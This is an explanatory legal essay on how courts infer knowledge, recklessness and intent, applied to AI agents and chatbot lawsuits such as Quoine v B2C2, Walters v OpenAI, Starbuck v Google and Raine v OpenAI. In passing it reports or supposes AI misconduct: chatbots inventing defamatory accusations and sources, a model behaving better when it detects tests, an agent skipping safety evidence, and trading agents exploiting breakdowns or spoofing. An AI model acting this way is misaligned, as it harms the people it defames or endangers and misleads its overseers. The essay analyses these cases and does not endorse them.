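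Some offences depend on an existing fact instead of a result. A person then counts as knowing the fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe it is false. An engineer who thought it 90% likely that reviewers relied on a monitoring script would probably count as knowing that they did. If a law doesn't say which state of mind an offence requires, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

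### What courts infer from conduct

English law also defines recklessness by what the defendant was aware of. In R v G (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to go out, but it spread to the building. An earlier case had allowed courts to convict people who gave no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable person. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that rule. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that the court held a person to be reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know about, to take that risk. The risk doesn't have to be "substantial", and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions* says English law doesn't specify how large it must be.

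A court doesn't have to believe a defendant who denies having noticed a risk. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes a trial judge who told jurors that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look inside, so they had to judge his intent by what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. Ashton also notes that a denial becomes harder to believe as the consequence becomes more obviously likely. So what a reasonable person would have noticed is evidence of what the defendant noticed, even where the legal test depends only on the defendant's own awareness.

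This works because people have a good idea of what others notice. The boys in R v G show its limits, since a child may miss a danger that any adult would see. An AI model is a harder case, because it may solve a difficult maths problem and then overlook something a child would see. A court would need evidence of how often the same model notices similar risks.

Some people try to avoid learning the relevant facts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) concerned Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company that copied everything except the appearance of a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. Pentalpha had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, and its chief executive knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The company then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't say that it had copied SEB's design, and the lawyer missed SEB's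 patent.

There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB took one of its customers to court. The Supreme Court held that a jury could still find that it had been wilfully blind, which counts as knowledge. This has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

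The judges could think of no reason to hide the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. They rejected a lower court's looser test, which treated ignoring a known risk as knowledge, because it would have made knowledge too much like recklessness.

Justice Kennedy disagreed that wilful blindness is knowledge, because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because juries already have to infer knowledge from conduct, and avoiding confirmation of a well-founded belief can be evidence of knowledge.

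A coding agent might meet both requirements if it suspected that reviewers relied on the script and it left their folder out of its search to avoid finding out. Leaving the folder out to save time would not be enough. Most decisions to skip safety evidence in Tafveez's experiment seem to have been of this more innocent kind.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and one of its own programs made about 98% of the trades that came from market-making, which is continually offering to buy and sell in order to keep a market active. The dispute began on 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make the necessary changes to this program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders, and the list of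 available orders shrank over the next six days.

Two users had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine to trade with. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The cheapest offers left came from B2C2, a trading company whose program had also run short of data. The program's designer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for this situation. The market rate at the time of the trades was about 0.04, so in 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

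Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knows this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake but didn't, provided that party also acted unconscionably.

Four of the five judges decided for B2C2 on this point because they thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. They then considered what B2C2 had known, in case the mistake did count.

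Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority examined the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept its offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They considered his knowledge up to the time of the trades, because otherwise someone could learn of a mistake after writing a program, leave it running to profit from it, and claim to have known nothing.

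The trial judge had accepted that the fallback price had legitimate purposes. Without one, the program would have stopped whenever the exchange ran out of orders. A high price also protected B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would pay it. He had also changed the program's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's oversight, but the judge accepted that he did not know about the oversight when he did so. The judge called the pricing opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

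On the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine saw the email as proof that he knew there had been a mistake. The majority replied that it showed only what he knew after the trades, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake would not have reacted like this. That seems right, because Boonen was inviting Quoine to investigate trades that had made B2C2 a very large profit.

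The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have set the trades aside. He objected that the majority's test required Boonen to have foreseen these particular errors, or to have foreseen that every trade at his price would be an error. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost at once that nothing in the wider market explained the price. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority considered this kind of hypothetical test artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without anyone reviewing the terms first.

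Mance's test is based on what B2C2 would have known if someone had been watching. This may be a fair way to decide who keeps a windfall that could easily be returned, but the Code's definitions of knowledge and recklessness require awareness at the time of the act. Mythos 5's answers to investigators about its attack would not be enough to show such awareness.

### When nobody chose the response

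B2C2's program was deterministic, which the Singapore Court of Appeal defined as always producing the same output from the same input. The majority also said it did only what its programmer had told it to do, without developing responses of its own. A program can have one of these properties without the other. A neural network with fixed weights can always give the same output for the same input, though nobody chose that output. A handwritten program that picks prices at random isn't deterministic, but a programmer still chose the range of prices.

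The majority reasons backwards from a program's output to somebody's reason for programming it. This works only if a person chose the response, whether or not the program is strictly deterministic.

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained an agent to make money, and the agent had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever orders ran low. The only explanation might be that high prices had earned more in training, perhaps because other traders' programs sometimes broke down. If the developers had never noticed this, they would lack the knowledge that the majority looked for, and the company could avoid the usual rules about mistakes by using an agent that nobody there understood.

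The trial judge expected the law to develop for cases where a program could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

The majority's choice of period is easier to apply to a learning agent. If the agent's developers read its logs, see that it profits from other traders' breakdowns and leave it running, they have acquired knowledge before the next contract. They could also acquire it from test results.

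### Recklessness, element by element

The Code's test of recklessness can be applied to the medical system in Bellot and colleagues' example when it gives everyone treatment 1. The system harms a patient if treatment 1 fails where treatment 0 would have worked. Based on the cure rates alone, the system could believe the chance of this is anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

The two ends of this range correspond to different beliefs about which patients each treatment would cure. An agent at 0 believes that treatment 1 cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured. An agent at 0.4 believes that treatment 0 would cure exactly the patients whom treatment 1 does not cure. Both agents give every patient treatment 1 and see 60% of them recover, so their records are identical.

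**Awareness of the risk.** The agent at 0.4 is aware of a risk and the agent at 0 is not. The blood pressure records narrow the range to between 0 and 0.2, which still leaves open whether the agent is aware of a risk. Giving everyone treatment 0 would show awareness, because no agent whose beliefs matched the known cure rates could think that harmless. Even then, a court might not accept a probability implied by an agent's choices as *conscious* disregard. A chain of thought that mentioned the risk before the treatment would be stronger evidence.

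**Size of the risk.** The Code does not define "substantial" numerically. A 40% chance of preventing a patient's recovery would surely qualify, and a much smaller chance might qualify if the patient could die. Under the English test, any risk the agent was aware of could be enough, if taking it was unreasonable. The agent would then count as unaware of a risk only if it assigned that risk a probability of exactly 0.

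The number of patients matters too. An agent that puts the probability of harm at 0.4 for each patient isn't practically certain to harm any particular one. But if it treats ten patients whose responses are independent, it should put the probability of harming at least one of them at 1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 99.4%. A literal reading of the Code's definition of knowledge might then cover harm to someone in the group, although the agent would be at most reckless towards each patient.

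**Justification.** Treatment 1 cures more people, so giving it is justified even for the agent at 0.4, as long as nobody can tell in advance which patients need treatment 0. Suppose each agent knows that a cheap test would identify any such patients, but skips it. The agent at 0 has a good excuse, because it believes the test would help nobody. The agent at 0.4 believes the test would raise the cure rate from 60% to 100%, so it is taking a large risk to save a little money.

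Skipping the test is also evidence of what the agent believes, if the observer knows how much the agent cares about money. Suppose the agent values the cost of the test at 0.01 of a recovery. If it chooses rationally, it will skip the test only if it believes the chance of harm is 0.01 or less. An agent that cares more about the budget might skip the test whatever it believes about harm. The bets on website traffic have the same problem.

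The **gross deviation** element compares the agent's conduct with an outside standard. A law-abiding doctor who believed that a cheap test would save four patients in ten would not skip it, so the agent at 0.4 would probably meet this element. The comparison still depends on the agent's beliefs, because the Code takes account of the circumstances known to the person. It is also unclear whom or what the agent should be compared with. In a discussion of what a defendant should have foreseen, Ashton asks whether the law's "reasonable person" should become a "reasonable algorithm". That standard might be higher for a system that can check every patient's records in seconds.

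### Intent in the system itself

Even if the medical agent met all of these elements, it could not be convicted, because it is not a legal person. Ashton nevertheless wants definitions of intent that apply to the system itself. An algorithm may learn, without its owner intending it, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call this a hard AI crime. The owner can't be convicted of helping either, because the law on helping with crimes requires someone else to have committed one.

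Ashton's starting point is existing law, particularly English law, which recognises both direct and indirect intent.

A person can directly intend a result without enjoying it, as when visiting the dentist, and without thinking it likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and hits still intended to kill. A person also directly intends the means they use to reach a goal. In one case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

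Lawyers also call indirect intent oblique intent. Under a definition the Law Commission proposed in 1993, a person intends a side effect when they know it would occur in the ordinary course of events if they achieved their aim. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance intends to kill the passengers in this sense, even if the bomb will probably fail to explode. An exception protects people who try to prevent the same kind of harm, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house to save the child.

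Ward and colleagues' definition excludes such side effects, so an agent could have no intent to cause harm under their test and still have oblique intent. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to cause criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim. He also expects courts to find oblique intent easier to establish, because they don't need to identify the exact aim. Courts would still have to establish that the system foresaw the harm.

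The best argument for these definitions is that some offences consist largely of an intention. US law, for instance, defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Honest traders also cancel orders, so if a bank's trading agent taught itself to spoof, neither the bank nor a regulator could identify the offence without some account of what the agent intended. An agreed definition would also help the bank test its agent, and make it harder for the bank to say it didn't know what the agent was doing.

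Ashton adds that an algorithm, unlike a human mind, can be inspected, and presumes that anyone with access can perfectly observe its judgements about what will happen. This is too optimistic for current language models, because lie detectors have performed badly on some models with hidden beliefs. Ashton also recognises the problem of model-free agents, which could do serious harm without foreseeing anything in the sense the law requires.

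An agent can also have a mental state without being responsible for what it does. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, who study law and AI, treat the criminal act, the mental state and the mental capacities needed for responsibility as separate requirements. A small child may take a toy knowing that it belongs to someone else, but the law does not hold the child criminally responsible. Abbott and Sarch argue that the law could coherently punish an AI system, partly by analogy with companies, but they conclude that it shouldn't because they think doing so would have serious drawbacks and require radical changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

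### How people judge a reckless robot

Jurors may be more willing than philosophers to call a machine reckless. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which an agent knowingly ran a risk of causing substantial harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants judged how wrong the action was, how much the agent was to blame, and whether it had been reckless or wanted to cause harm.

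Participants judged wrongness, blame, recklessness and the desire to harm fairly similarly for all three kinds of agent. Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people were speaking loosely by letting them say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, but participants were unwilling to say this.

Unexpectedly, people were less willing to blame the robot when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense that blaming a robot for real harm could let the humans responsible escape blame. This is possible, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

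Participants read that the agent knew about the risk, which a court would have to establish. The results show how people judge a robot they have been told was aware of a risk, but not whether people could infer that awareness from its behaviour. A jury that finds it natural to say "the robot knew" may ask for too little evidence that it did.

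## Lawsuits over chatbot harms and whose knowledge counts

Stuart and Kneer told their participants what the robot knew, but nobody supplies that fact in lawsuits over chatbots. The defendant in these lawsuits is a company, because nobody can sue a chatbot. Plaintiffs often have to show what people at the company knew about text that none of them saw the chatbot write.

Defamation suits raise this problem most directly. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court based this rule on the First Amendment, so it applies in every state. Private individuals can often win by proving negligence.

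### A radio host and an invented embezzlement

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun rights group had brought against Washington state's attorney general. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole document, it replied that it had no internet access. He kept asking, and it eventually produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was the group's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl worked this out within an hour and a half, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

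In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link and OpenAI warned users about errors. It also held that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and had suffered no damage, as he admitted.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the chatbot would sometimes generate false information. The court replied that this reasoning would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors.

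The court treated Walters as a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice. Judge Cason found none because, in words quoted by the think tank AEI, there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

Under this reasoning, a person can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing that a particular statement is mistaken. Similarly, the medical agent could be practically certain of harming somebody in a group without being certain of harming any particular patient. In its court filing, OpenAI (2023) argued that it had known nothing about Walters or the answers Riehl received.

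Walters's lawyers replied that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The comparison has some force, because a company that warns users about errors must know that errors happen. But nobody at OpenAI chose to accuse Walters of anything, whereas a gossip chooses to repeat a particular rumour about a particular person.

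The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to learn much from. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he also points out that the court seemed to treat any effort to reduce errors as ruling out actual malice. That would go too far, because a company can work hard to improve its chatbot's average accuracy and still ignore a particular falsehood that somebody has reported.

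### When the company has had a complaint

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google did ignore such reports. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, and exchanged emails with a Google employee. He complained again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

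In July 2026 the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She made no finding about what Google knew, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Starbuck will later have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

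He will also have to prove it about particular people. When the defendant is an organisation, courts require the plaintiff to "bring home" the state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper this might be the reporter or editor who approved the story, but nobody approves a chatbot's answers one by one. Adams noted that teams of people create and manage AI tools, and she would not rule out that some of those responsible were in Google's legal department.

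The court has not seen the letters. They were sent before the chatbot made any of the 22 statements, so they could only have described what it had already produced. Adams reasoned that the letters might have listed the same 22 statements and reached staff who could have prevented the statements but did nothing. However, if the story about the shooting was new in October, nobody could have learned of it from a letter sent in August.

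Google may still have learned from the letters that its chatbot kept falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes. If staff had then asked it 50 questions about his past and received false accusations in 30 of the answers, they would have had good reason to expect more, without knowing what the next accusation would be. A court would have to decide whether ignoring that risk is reckless disregard for the truth of a statement the chatbot had not yet made. The Singapore judges' approach was to count what a programmer learned up to the time of the trades. That would favour Starbuck, since each new answer is a new publication.

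Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI invented sources for its claims. Courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice, because a person who makes up a source knows that it doesn't exist. That inference fails for a chatbot, which can produce a false citation without anyone at the company knowing. A refusal to correct an error after a complaint is better evidence, because people make that decision.

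### A chatbot's confession

Some of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot's own answers to questions. According to those answers, it had a deliberate, engineered bias against people Google's executives disagree with politically, and it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe its answers.

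Adams allowed both statements to count for now. She thought the AI might be able to examine its own programming, find that Google had designed it to defame people, and report this accurately. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her calling the theory "sensational".

The law professor Eugene Volokh had already objected to this use of a chatbot's answers in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He doubts that the answers are admissions by Google, or even evidence of the facts. He adds that actual malice refers to the company's state of mind, not the AI's. But he thinks Starbuck might be able to establish actual malice if he can prove that Google continued to publish the statements after its executives and lawyers knew of them.

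Volokh's doubts about the confession seem right. A language model's training doesn't normally give it a record of its developers' private motives, and it may agree with whatever a question suggests. Someone could test this by asking the chatbot whether Google had engineered it to defame an invented person. If it confessed as often as it did about Starbuck, the Starbuck confession would be worthless as evidence of Google's motives. The number of users who received such answers is easier to check, because Google should be able to estimate it from its logs.

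Better evidence about the model wouldn't solve the legal problem. Suppose a probe like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues built showed that the model represented the accusations as false while writing them. The model would then have knowingly produced a falsehood in their sense, but it might still be that no one at Google knew. If engineers had run the probe at the time and read the result, Starbuck could argue that they knew the accusations were false.

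### Wolf River, Keene and a court in Munich

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, probably has less to prove. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers had cancelled contracts after reading the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices.

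The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls this a considerably stronger case than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can identify lost business, including one contract worth $150,000. Wolf River has estimated its losses at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not address whether Google was at fault.

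Wolf River alleges that none of the web pages Google cited contained the accusation. If so, a program could have compared the summary with its sources before anyone saw it. Wolf River could then argue that a careful publisher would have caught the error, without showing what anyone at Google believed.

James Keene, a former FBI operative, makes a similar allegation about a Wikipedia article that Google cited. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a new complaint on 14 October, alleging that AI Overviews still made false claims about him in late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. One claim was that he was serving a life sentence.

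A court in Munich has gone further than any of these American rulings. In May 2026, it held Google directly liable for an AI Overview that wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court granted an interim injunction, an order to stop while the case continues. German courts can grant such orders without proof of fault, so the publisher didn't need to show what anyone at Google had known.

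### What OpenAI is said to have known about harm to users

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI disregarded safety warnings from experts inside and outside the company (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*) and played down dangerous errors (WUSF, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

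Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes claims for product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. These generally require less proof of a state of mind than a public figure's defamation claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Defective product design | Usually nothing |
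| Negligence | It should have foreseen the harm and taken more care |
| Deceptive practices (for civil penalties in Florida) | It knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair |
| Defamation of a public figure | It knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was |

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

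Warnings from experts are direct evidence of what people at OpenAI had heard. Conversations with ChatGPT show what the product did, but not whether anyone at the company knew about it. Safety tests fall in between, because if staff saw a model encourage delusions in a test, they had reason to expect the same in use. A clean test result is a weaker excuse if staff also had evidence that the model behaved better when it detected signs of a test.

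*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows how a company's systems can hold information that perhaps no employee has seen. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

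A flag in a database doesn't show that a person knew Adam was in danger. But people at OpenAI decided in advance what would happen when the system raised a flag. A court could ask what they knew then, for example whether they had seen how often high-confidence flags were correct.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against such claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault.

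Suppose a trading agent teaches itself to exploit other companies' breakdowns. Californian law bars its developer from arguing in court that the agent alone was responsible, but the developer can still argue that nothing in training or testing had suggested the agent would do this. The two sides would then have to dispute what the agent's earlier behaviour gave the developer reason to expect. The law also doesn't change the requirement that public figures prove actual malice when they sue for defamation.

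### Judging the company by what it did

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so laws that depend on intention could leave nobody liable for what the agents do. They would instead hold the people and companies behind a system to objective standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which would avoid most questions about mental states.

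For defamation, they compare a chatbot to a badly designed product rather than to a reckless journalist. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as filtering the output. Suppose a filter would block 90 of every 100 false accusations, but also 400 of every 10,000 true reports of crime. The court could decide whether a reasonable company would use that filter, and it would not need to find out what anybody believed.

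The strongest objection comes from the purpose of the actual malice rule, which is to stop the fear of lawsuits from discouraging discussion of public issues. Ayres and Balkin answer that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be discouraged from speaking. But its owner can be, since a company that had to pay for careless errors about politicians might make its chatbot refuse to discuss any accusation against them, including true ones. The rule also comes from the Constitution, so a state legislature couldn't simply replace it for chatbots.

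Reasonable care may also be hard to define. Goldman notes that if courts judge companies by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard because it largely sets that practice, while smaller companies may fall short.

Objective standards still depend on an inference from behaviour, because a company only has to guard against harm it could foresee. An expert who testifies that tests made a chatbot's harmful answer foreseeable is predicting how the chatbot would behave with new users and questions. The blood pressure example shows how such a prediction can fail even with perfect records.

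### Using the AI's goals as evidence against people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would examine the system's behaviour more closely, as evidence of human fault, without making AI a legal person. They cite Roman law, under which a slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund provided by the master. If a deal went wrong, creditors could recover from the master up to the value of the fund, or the full amount if the slave had acted on the master's orders.

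In their main example, a user makes a lawful request to an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user never asked for any copying, and the developer can argue that the product has many lawful uses.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that a court use how far the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how far it predicts results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would also draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

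The main difficulty is that a system may have a goal that no person shares. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin that its trainers had rewarded it for getting. An AI system may also foresee a harm that never occurred to its developers. Its safety design is better evidence of human fault than its goals or foresight, because people choose the design and their documents may record why.

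The court would also have to establish the system's goals. An investigator could test whether the agents copied the material as a means to writing the report by offering them the same information under a free licence and seeing whether they stopped copying. This test, from Ward and colleagues, requires a working copy of the agents as they were at the time. Even a clear result would not show whether the user or developer expected the copying.

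### Measuring what a company could find out

A company's computers can hold facts that none of its employees has read. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) proposes to count some of these facts as the company's knowledge. The idea draws on a theory in philosophy that a person's notebook or phone can be part of their mind. Perrier scores how well a company can establish a fact by how quickly and how reliably its systems could do so:

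score = 1 / (1 + t/τ) × (1 − e<sub>1</sub>)(1 − e<sub>2</sub>)(1 − e<sub>3</sub>)

Here t is the expected time a search would take, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The three error rates are for finding the information, any AI-written summary of it, and checking the result. The company's score is the best that any of its available methods could achieve, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

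Suppose Google wanted to find out whether its chatbot was still accusing Starbuck of crimes, and a search of its logs would take 1 hour. With a reference time of 9 hours and error rates of 10%, 5% and 2%, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.75. If the threshold is 0.7, Google would count as knowing. If the search took 9 hours, the score would fall to about 0.42, which is too low to count as knowing.

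Under this formula, checking a result can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, because the formula includes the check's own errors but not the errors it catches. This is odd, since checking a result ought to make it more reliable. Multiplying the terms also assumes that the errors are independent. Perrier acknowledges this and recommends measuring the combined error rate when they are not, as may happen when one language model checks another's work.

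A more basic objection is that the score measures what a company could find out, even if nobody has ever looked. Just by buying a faster search engine, a company could come to count as "knowing" thousands of new facts. The score fits laws about what a company should have known, but it is a poor fit for actual malice, because a court has to find the knowledge or recklessness in particular people. The measure could also reward a company for keeping its logs disorganized.

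Perrier suggests that declining to run an easy search could be evidence of wilful blindness, and the score could show how easy the search was. But under the Supreme Court's test in the deep fryer case, someone must also have believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. To prove that about Google, Starbuck would need evidence of how its staff responded to his complaints, such as an email telling an engineer not to search the logs.
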